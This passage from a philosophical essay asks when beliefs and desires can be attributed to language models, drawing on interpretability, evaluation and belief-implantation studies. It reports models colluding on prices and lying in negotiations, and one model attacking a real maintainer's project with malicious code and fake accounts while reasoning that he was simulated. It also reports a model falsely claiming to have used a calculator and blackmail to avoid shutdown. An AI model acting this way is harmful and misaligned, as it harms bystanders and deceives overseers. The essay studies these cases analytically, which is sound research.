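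An interpretationist can attribute each belief to whichever candidate it helps to explain, so different beliefs can have different owners. The belief about the capital of California belongs to the network, because nearly every character draws on it. The belief about the rota belongs to the conversation, and the theory about resentment belongs to the faith healer. Attributing the healer's theory to the network would be over-attribution even if the healer really believed it.

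### Whether any goals are stable

An interpreter also needs to know which desires to attribute to a model across different prompts. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that a chatbot has only one. Following Dennett, he attributes whatever beliefs and desires help predict its behavior. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then inferred that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing a belief about the wedding, although in another trial ChatGPT answered Paris.

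Frankish proposes that chatbots have a great many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game, much as a chess computer wants only to play chess. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A prompt can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. People want to communicate because they have needs that others can help with. A chatbot has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to add that ChatGPT wanted to inform him.

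This explains both the doctor and the faith healer conversations with a single desire. The healer's diagnosis is a good move under altered rules, so it need not express a belief about earache. Frankish also considers whether the model has beliefs only about which sentences are good moves, and suspects that both descriptions would predict the same behaviour.

Frankish's argument for a single desire is weaker for systems that do more than chat. He attributes many desires to people because their words connect with everything else they do. Assistants now search and edit code, and Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for profit. It agreed on prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. A defender of Frankish could say that this is the same game with more kinds of move, but an interpreter would still need to attribute the goal of making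 a profit to Claude to predict its moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence from games left open whether a model's dispositions to act are robust enough for goals to explain them. Games are useful here because the payoffs determine what a player with a given goal should do. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed 4 points and an even chance of 10 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 5 points on average, so a player trying to maximize points should take it. Researchers can keep these payoffs but describe the player as a reckless trader in one version and a cautious widow in another. If the model gambles as the trader but not as the widow, the goal of maximizing points can't explain both choices, and the model is probably writing what it expects such people to do.

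A model that plays different characters might still have one stable goal that explains the variation, just as an employee who drafts speeches for opposing sides does both because she wants to do her job. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose something similar, that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and also takes on goals from the prompt. If this is right, the model should, for example, refuse some roles and drop others when a user is in danger. Beckmann and Butlin object that the proposal does not cover cases in which a model's character changes without anyone asking it to.

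### How far a consistent assistant helps

The objection that charitable interpretation finds only a character's beliefs is strongest against a model with only pretraining, which will continue anyone's text. Post-training makes one character the default. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal states. The states differed mainly in how close they were to those of the helpful assistant. In one long conversation, a user who kept asking a model about its experience gradually moved it away from the assistant, until it described itself as conscious. When the researchers held its internal state near the assistant's, it stopped doing so. The assistant is therefore a character that the model tends to stay in but can leave.

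Unlike Holmes's opinions, some of the assistant's preferences also appear outside the character's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a problem about dice (heads) or help to poison a city's water (tails). The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model gave the two results roughly equal probability across many versions of the test. The network may have come to share the assistant's preferences, or the assistant's traits may carry over into other text.

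Beckmann and Butlin consider what would happen if training removed every stable character except the assistant. Each model would then have one mind, and it would hardly matter whether we called it the network's or the assistant's. An interpretationist should accept this, because if nothing the system does fits a different set of beliefs, she has no reason to suspect that an author with other opinions is behind the character. A willingness to play a faith healer on request wouldn't be evidence of a second mind, since people can act too. Existing models don't meet this condition, because users can still push them into characters with different values, sometimes without asking them to play a role.

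Consistent answers can also come from more than one character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denials would be the same in both cases, but only Alice would be hiding a belief.

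Consistency also doesn't remove what the assistant has picked up from human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Even if developers trained a model to mention the blazer in every conversation, a belief that it owned one would not explain anything else it did.

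## When a model's words differ from its processing or conduct

The vending-machine program's claim about wearing a blazer is easy to recognize as a mistake because a program has no body. Other mismatches take an experiment to find. A model may misdescribe how it got an answer, define a concept correctly and then misapply it, or call an action harmful and then take it. Someone who has only the model's words will attribute beliefs to it that the rest of the evidence doesn't support.

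### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Then they followed how the features affected one another and the answer. They found two routes running side by side:

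1. One route estimates the total. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other route works out only the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and many web pages explain it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating people's explanations, which a model can do well without checking whether they match how it adds.

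An interpreter who takes the reply at face value will still be right about the sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 also affects how the model handles text that looks nothing like a sum. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model predicted that a measurement starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, since earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also helped the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Because one internal state influences so many kinds of behaviour, there is good reason to credit the model with some knowledge of arithmetic, but its explanation is weak evidence that it knows how it adds.

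Some of the model's explanations accurately describe something that affected its answer. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were already active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

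In another test, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one and seems to have guessed. In a version where the user had suggested an answer, it chose its steps to reach that answer. A reader couldn't tell from the style of the pre-eclampsia and calculator explanations which one to trust.

These are a few cases from a small 2024 model, and the tracing method captures only part of what a network does. More recent models usually reason in writing before they answer, so writing down the carried 1 may now be part of how they reach the sum. But written reasoning can also mislead, and the clearest evidence comes from the reasons a 2026 model gave for attacking a stranger's software.

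### Why exams work on people

Teachers often test whether a student understands a concept by asking for a definition and a few examples. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this is reasonable for people but may not be for models. People could misunderstand what a haiku is in countless ways, but they actually do so in only a few, and consistently. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

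They put this formally. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it counts as an instance and a 0 if it doesn't. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions *S* with this property:

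If *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

No person answers all the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. As a simplified example, suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-6-5 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Human mistake: the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
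| Human mistake: any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mistake no person makes | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because any person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. A model with the interpretation in the last row would also reject it, but would accept a poem of 5, 6 and 5 syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding Potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A test designed for people is therefore a good test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

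A charitable interpreter makes a similar assumption whenever she hears a good definition and credits the speaker with the concept.

### Correct definitions and incorrect uses

Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but produced words that did not rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. Afterwards, it seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme.

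To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. Some of the examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.

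| Task | Failure score, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

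A model that guessed would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rates in the first row to give guessing a score of 1. A score of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27% of the time, which is a lot for a system that has just given the right definition.

Such mistakes could come from a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept. An interpreter could attribute that idea and make sense of everything else, just as she can with Mira, who swaps the words "parsley" and "coriander". To check for this, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, which leaves an interpreter with no stable idea to attribute. The rate was about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 still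 did badly at using the concepts, so a consistent misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation in its case.

A further test used questions from a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. After the same doubling, the average failure score was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the test misses cases where a model grades its own wrong answer as right. In their example, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then disagreed with its own answer. A grading error like this need not show a misunderstanding of the concept, since many people who can define a second cousin would need to draw a family tree to get this question right.

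The framework also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students who have memorised a definition often can't. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with a harder keystone that includes several correct uses as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers also give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would be more convincing.

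Millière and Buckner point out that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. A language model processes tokens, which don't directly show how a word sounds, so it may misjudge a rhyme even if it has the concept of rhyme. A person reading a foreign language can make the same mistake. This explanation is less helpful for the failures in game theory, where sound doesn't matter.

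### Getting an easy question right every time

Every model in the Potemkin experiments is old by the standards of late 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

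The questions come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that got one right also got the others right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several attempts was enough, they scored 100%. But when they had to succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, scored 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

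A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. An interpreter who sees one correct answer will naturally assume that the model can do that kind of task, because an adult who correctly counts the mugs in one picture can count them in the next. The top models could do every kind of task in the exam, but not reliably.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the results are a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general. The results are also weak evidence of Potemkin understanding in current models. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs in a picture may have a problem with image processing rather than with the concept of counting.

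### Self-description and behaviour

Models also describe their own character. Recent models' answers are fairly stable, so an interpreter can't ignore them on the grounds that they change whenever the question is reworded. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports giving eight models an 18-item questionnaire about their general outlook on the world, ten times each. A reworded version produced nearly the same average scores, with a correlation of 0.99. Across a broader set of 119 positions, a model disagreed with itself 13% of the time on average and with other models 22% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself least, at 5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash most, at 21%.

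A person who gave such steady answers would probably act in ways that fit them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether models do, by comparing the personality traits they reported with their behaviour in five tasks. It looked for the links between trait and behaviour that psychologists find in people. The models' self-reports were stable, but small and medium-sized models showed the expected links about as often as chance would predict, and the largest models showed them only sporadically.

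More recent models do somewhat better when the questions are about specific habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) observed 14 models carrying out everyday tasks and recorded their behaviour on 23 points, such as what they do when they can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. Each model then described its own typical behaviour by choosing from a set of options, ten times for each point. The option it chose most often matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random choice, which is about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

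Even this modest success doesn't require self-knowledge. A model could often describe itself correctly just by describing how AI assistants generally behave. A better test would focus on behaviour that differs between models, and check whether each model's self-description fits its own behaviour better than it fits the other models' behaviour.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for its public models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected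 real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by rerunning the scenario with a simulated internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

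On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. From each version of the summary, they did two things:

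- They let the model continue the task, and recorded whether it completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.
- They separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

When the researchers added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they added all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

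Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or none in the rest.

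Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. When asked about this, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, although human programmers commonly use such files. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026. In others, it argued that the designers of a test would never make it depend on a real stranger, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the test. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported them.

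They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, in its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
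| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out an attack, but an interpreter should not attribute the same attitudes to both. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected an attack to fail, it might attack when it expected to succeed. Opus 5.5 might not, though its record is also hard to interpret, because newer Anthropic models often reason that they may be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and this suspicion generally leads them not to attack.

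GPT-6 Astra's attacks are also ambiguous. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, as they were in this experiment. Attacking a target it has correctly identified as fake may break the rules of the exercise, but it does not show that the model is willing to hurt a real person.

### The objection that people do this too

People also misdescribe their own minds and fail to act on what they say. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its research on Claude, says that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", but few can state the rule, and some will make one up if pressed. When a smoker says that cigarettes are killing her and then lights another, we don't conclude that she has no beliefs about cigarettes.

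The example of a smoker who warns others against smoking is a good reply to the claim that a mismatch between words and deeds rules out belief, but a weaker one to the claim that we should rely less on what models say. The smoker's belief that smoking is harmful shows in much of what she does. She buys nicotine patches, tells her children never to start and isn't surprised when her doctor mentions her lungs. Her craving explains why she smokes anyway. Anyone who knows people could have predicted that she would both warn others and keep smoking, so the mismatch hardly affects how we interpret her. But someone interpreting a model often doesn't know in advance which of its statements will predict what it does.

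*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) gives a reason for treating a person's words differently from a machine's. When a person says she is in pain, we also rely on knowing that she has a nervous system, learned what pain is as a child by feeling it, and has a body that can be injured. We have no such support for a machine's words. Konigsberg concludes that behaviour alone can't establish that a system reasons or understands.

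An interpretationist doesn't have to go that far about belief. One of Block's Martians would share none of our ancestry, but after a year of watching him work, argue and change his mind, we could know a great deal about what he believed. We need only a few sentences from another person, because our shared biology and upbringing let us fairly assume the rest of the pattern of behavior, but with a language model we have to check that the rest is there.

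### When fluent text misleads

Fluent text is most likely to mislead an interpreter about a belief when all three of these conditions hold:

- The wording is common in human writing, so a model can produce it by predicting what people write.
- The process behind the wording is unlike the one that leads people to use it.
- The interpreter has seen only what the model says.

A model's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the 1 meets all three conditions until someone looks inside the network. A definition of haiku from a model that can't identify one also meets them, until someone asks the model to pick out the haiku from a set of poems. People also often write that an attack would harm a real person, and an interpreter who only asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer would have expected it to leave the project alone.

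If any one of the conditions fails, the risk is much lower. The manager's question about her rota, for example, has no stock answer. The explanation about pre-eclampsia could have come from a textbook, but the diagnosis did affect the answer, so believing the explanation leads to no mistake. An interpreter who has watched a model work for a week has more evidence than the model's account of itself.

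The second condition is the hardest to check without looking inside the model, but mistakes can reveal the process. A person who adds by carrying may forget to carry and get 85 for 36 + 59, but she won't make that mistake with 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could be off by ten in either direction on either sum. Mistakes that don't fit a model's explanation are a reason to doubt the explanation, even when the model's answers are nearly always right.

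### Attributing something else

When a model's words don't match its processing or conduct, the mismatch counts against the belief the words suggest, but another belief often fits the evidence better. Claude 3.5 Haiku can be credited with knowing that 36 and 59 make 95, and with knowing how schools teach addition. It might also falsely believe that it adds by carrying. That depends on whether its claim about carrying affects anything else, such as which sums it expects to get wrong. If the claim appears only when someone asks for an explanation, there is little reason to treat it as a belief.

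A model that defines a haiku correctly but can't recognise one may still know which definition is right, just as a law student can know the definition of negligence but be unable to spot it in a case. An interpreter should credit the model and the student with knowing the definition, but not with the skill of applying it.

Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. One possibility is that it believed throughout that the maintainer was real, but wanted to finish the task more than it wanted to avoid harm. On this reading its answers were sincere and only its priorities were bad. Another possibility is that its view changed with the situation, so that it took the maintainer to be real when someone asked and simulated when it was at work. Or it may not have considered the matter while it was working. Across the models, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57%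 of the runs that included an attack. (A character who gives decent answers to moral questions could also account for what it said, but not for the attack.)

Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5's view of the maintainer changed during the task. In runs with all 16 pieces of information, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had learned supported this. But if that opinion had led it to attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made attacks less common. That evidence made no difference, while the direct instruction not to attack made a large one. Mythos 5's behavior seems to have depended more on what it had permission to do than on whom it would hurt.

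Researchers could separate these readings further by giving the model, during the attack, a side task whose correct answer depends on whether the maintainer is real. For example, they could ask it to list everyone whose personal data it has handled, so that the institute can notify them. If it lists the maintainer and continues the attack, it probably believed the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. If it leaves the maintainer out but includes that person when given the same request outside the task, its belief probably changed with the situation.

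## Testing for belief by controlling the training text

Developers who suspect that a model copied an answer can change its training text. They can leave out a whole subject, or add documents that make a claim found nowhere else. They can then give the model new tasks and check whether attributing a belief to it still predicts what it does.

### Schneider's test for consciousness

Schneider and Turner's test for consciousness, which Birch thinks today's chatbots could game, depends on withholding text from the machine. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) explains how it would work. Developers keep a machine off the internet and stop it from learning much about consciousness or the brain. An examiner then asks it, through a chat terminal, about ideas such as life after death or two people swapping bodies. People grasp these ideas with almost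 no training, and even young children can follow a body-swap film. Schneider thinks this is because we are familiar with our own experience, so if a machine that has never read about such ideas also handles them easily, the best explanation is that it is conscious too. A machine could fail the test and still be conscious, as an infant would.

It is hard to decide how much to withhold from the training text. One of Schneider's sample questions is whether the machine could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, the machine needs the concept of survival, as well as words like "sad" or "afraid" to express a reaction. A clever machine might work out from those words alone what a person would say.

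Udell and Schwitzgebel grant that developers could find the right amount, but they argue that the test has an "audience problem". The test is needed only by people who suspect that a machine could convincingly appear conscious through a process that doesn't involve consciousness. Suppose that a machine passes, and engineers find that it said deletion would be sad because it linked deletion with death and death with sadness. Anyone who had the original suspicion should also suspect that this process doesn't involve consciousness. In *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, a short version for the magazine Nautilus, they add that few examiners would have just the right degree of doubt.

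### What carries over to belief

Both interpretationists and representationalists can use a test for belief. An interpretationist who doubts that a model believes a claim is unsure what the model would do in other situations, and new tasks can settle that. If engineers trace the model's success to one internal state that carries the claim and guides many different actions, they have found roughly what a representationalist means by a belief, so their explanation doesn't compete with one that appeals to belief.

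Schneider's reason for withholding text applies less well to belief. She assumes that a conscious being can also get ideas about consciousness from its own experience, but most beliefs about history or distant places come only from reading or hearing about them. Someone who has never read or heard about Napoleon has no beliefs about him, and neither would a model. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests a similar experiment on consciousness with WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, and predicts that a model whose training data never mentioned consciousness would not discuss it. If a model failed to discuss a topic missing from its training data, that would not be evidence either way about whether models have beliefs. Withholding text is more useful for testing whether a model can work out something it could not have read.

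### Models that have read nothing recent

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists others with cut-offs from 1913 to 2024. Their makers mostly want to study the past or test forecasts with a model that can't have read the outcome.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. That text contains nothing about digital computers. They showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few Python programs and asked for new ones. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function but changed a plus sign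 to a minus sign.

Copying explains every character of that answer except the crucial one. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but the evidence is weak. In their main comparison, a model got credit for a problem if any of 100 attempts was right, and all the correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. Models trained on the web did far better. People also wrote about ciphers and algebra long before 1931. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers changed the encoding function, for example by also reversing the message, and talkie changed its decoding function to match.

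Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. An earlier version of talkie could name the president in 1936 and list the laws he had signed, and the current version can generate facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several such models on 1,744 historical events. None could describe more than 0.9% of the events after its cut-off date, but the models also did poorly on earlier events. One version of Luo and colleagues' own model described 20.3% of the events before its cut-off, and also gave the right year for only 6.2%. The training data may therefore have included a good deal of later text that the models couldn't reproduce when tested.

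Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913. The library records gave the year each series started, so later volumes got through the filter. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could leak in too and would be much harder to detect than a stray date.

Post-training can also bring back what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues trained talkie using a current Claude model's ratings of its replies, and after this training an early version wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building each reply in their training examples from words in a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

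### Implanting a false claim

Researchers who insert a claim know exactly what the new documents contain. If the claim is false, the model's older training text will mostly contradict it or not mention it, so the researchers can tell which source an answer follows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot that had already finished its training. For each claim, they did the following:

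1. They described in several paragraphs a world in which the claim is true, including supporting reasons and consequences.
2. They had a language model write 40,000 varied documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters.
3. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without these the chatbot tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained the chatbot to predict all this text, as in pretraining.

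For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in the chatbot's instructions, and editing its parameters directly.

One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). To test how widely the chatbot applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model classified each response by the temperature it fitted, skipping unclear cases. Across the 24 claims, direct editing worked badly, but chatbots trained on documents and those given only instructions usually acted on the claim unless it was blatantly false.

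The two successful methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the chatbots. The researchers either told the chatbots that some of their training had been false and that they should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Chatbots that had only instructions often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and argued back. Having a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made almost no difference. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F.

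How well a claim took hold depended on how plausible it was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Behaviour after training on documents | Could a strict probe still tell it from a truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Withstood challenge | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenge | In two of five cases |
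| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenge | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The success in the first row is less impressive because the original chatbot already treated many of those claims as likely. For the gravity claim, the chatbot used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. An interpreter could say that the chatbot knew what the law would imply, but not that it had a settled belief that the law is true.

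These experiments also test the idea that a model merely passes on the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text. Nobody who wrote about cakes for this experiment believed that cakes need to be baked at 450°F. The critic can reply that the researchers invented the claim, much as Block's programmers invented Bertha's husband, and that the chatbot repeats it.

That reply is hard to dismiss because the invented worlds included consequences of the claims, so some of the 40,000 documents may have discussed bakery safety or oven design. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents made a claim spread much further than training on paraphrases of a single description. Variety may help a model form a belief, but it also gives the model more text to copy.

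### A baseline for the cake claim

A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing two ways of predicting the chatbot's choices. This test is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

She would first choose some consequences of the cake claim and remove every mention of them from the new documents. Then she would write two sets of predictions. She would make the first by assuming that the chatbot believes cakes need 450°F, has its other beliefs about ovens, and wants to do the task well. She would base the second only on how often sentences like each possible answer appear in the new documents and the older training text. Meta has not published Llama's training text, so she would need a model whose training text she can search. The useful choices are those where the two sets of predictions differ.

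| Task | If the chatbot believes cakes need 450°F | If it follows the most common similar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gas mark to a British recipe for sponge cake | Gas mark 8 | Gas mark 4 |
| Order paper for lining cake tins | Dearer paper, safe to 480°F | Cheaper paper, safe to 425°F |
| Advise someone whose sponge came out pale and raw at 350°F | Turn the oven up | Bake it for longer |

As a check, she could ask what temperature to use for a casserole that normally cooks at 350°F. If the chatbot answers 450°F, the training has made that number more likely whenever ovens come up, which is different from a belief about cakes.

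Suppose she has 100 choices like those in the table. The belief-based prediction gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 each time, and the frequency-based one gives the opposite answer 0.7. She can score both with the log loss used in pretraining, where lower is better and an even guess scores 0.69. If the chatbot makes the choice that fits the belief 75 times, the losses are:

Belief: −0.75 log 0.8 − 0.25 log 0.2 ≈ 0.57

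Frequency: −0.75 log 0.3 − 0.25 log 0.7 ≈ 0.99

Attributing the belief to the chatbot then predicts its choices better than frequency or guessing does. If the chatbot makes that choice only 40 times, the belief-based loss rises to about 1.05, while the frequency-based loss falls to 0.70. In that case, the chatbot would have learned to repeat the claim without using it much.

She could make the comparison stricter by training a second copy of the chatbot on documents that mention cakes and 450°F equally often but call the temperature a myth. Simple counts of which words occur together would be the same for both copies, but only the original should order the more expensive paper.

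A sceptic may object that counting sentences is too crude a comparison, and that a better predictor trained on the same text would do as well as attributing a belief. It might, but if it could get from a cake temperature to a choice of baking paper, it would be combining the claim with facts about heat and paper. Whether the predictor also had the belief would then be an open question.

### When training carries over to unlike situations

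Some work on alignment comes close to this comparison, although it concerns values more than factual beliefs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. If a model mainly copies what resembles its situation, this should have worked well, but it lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

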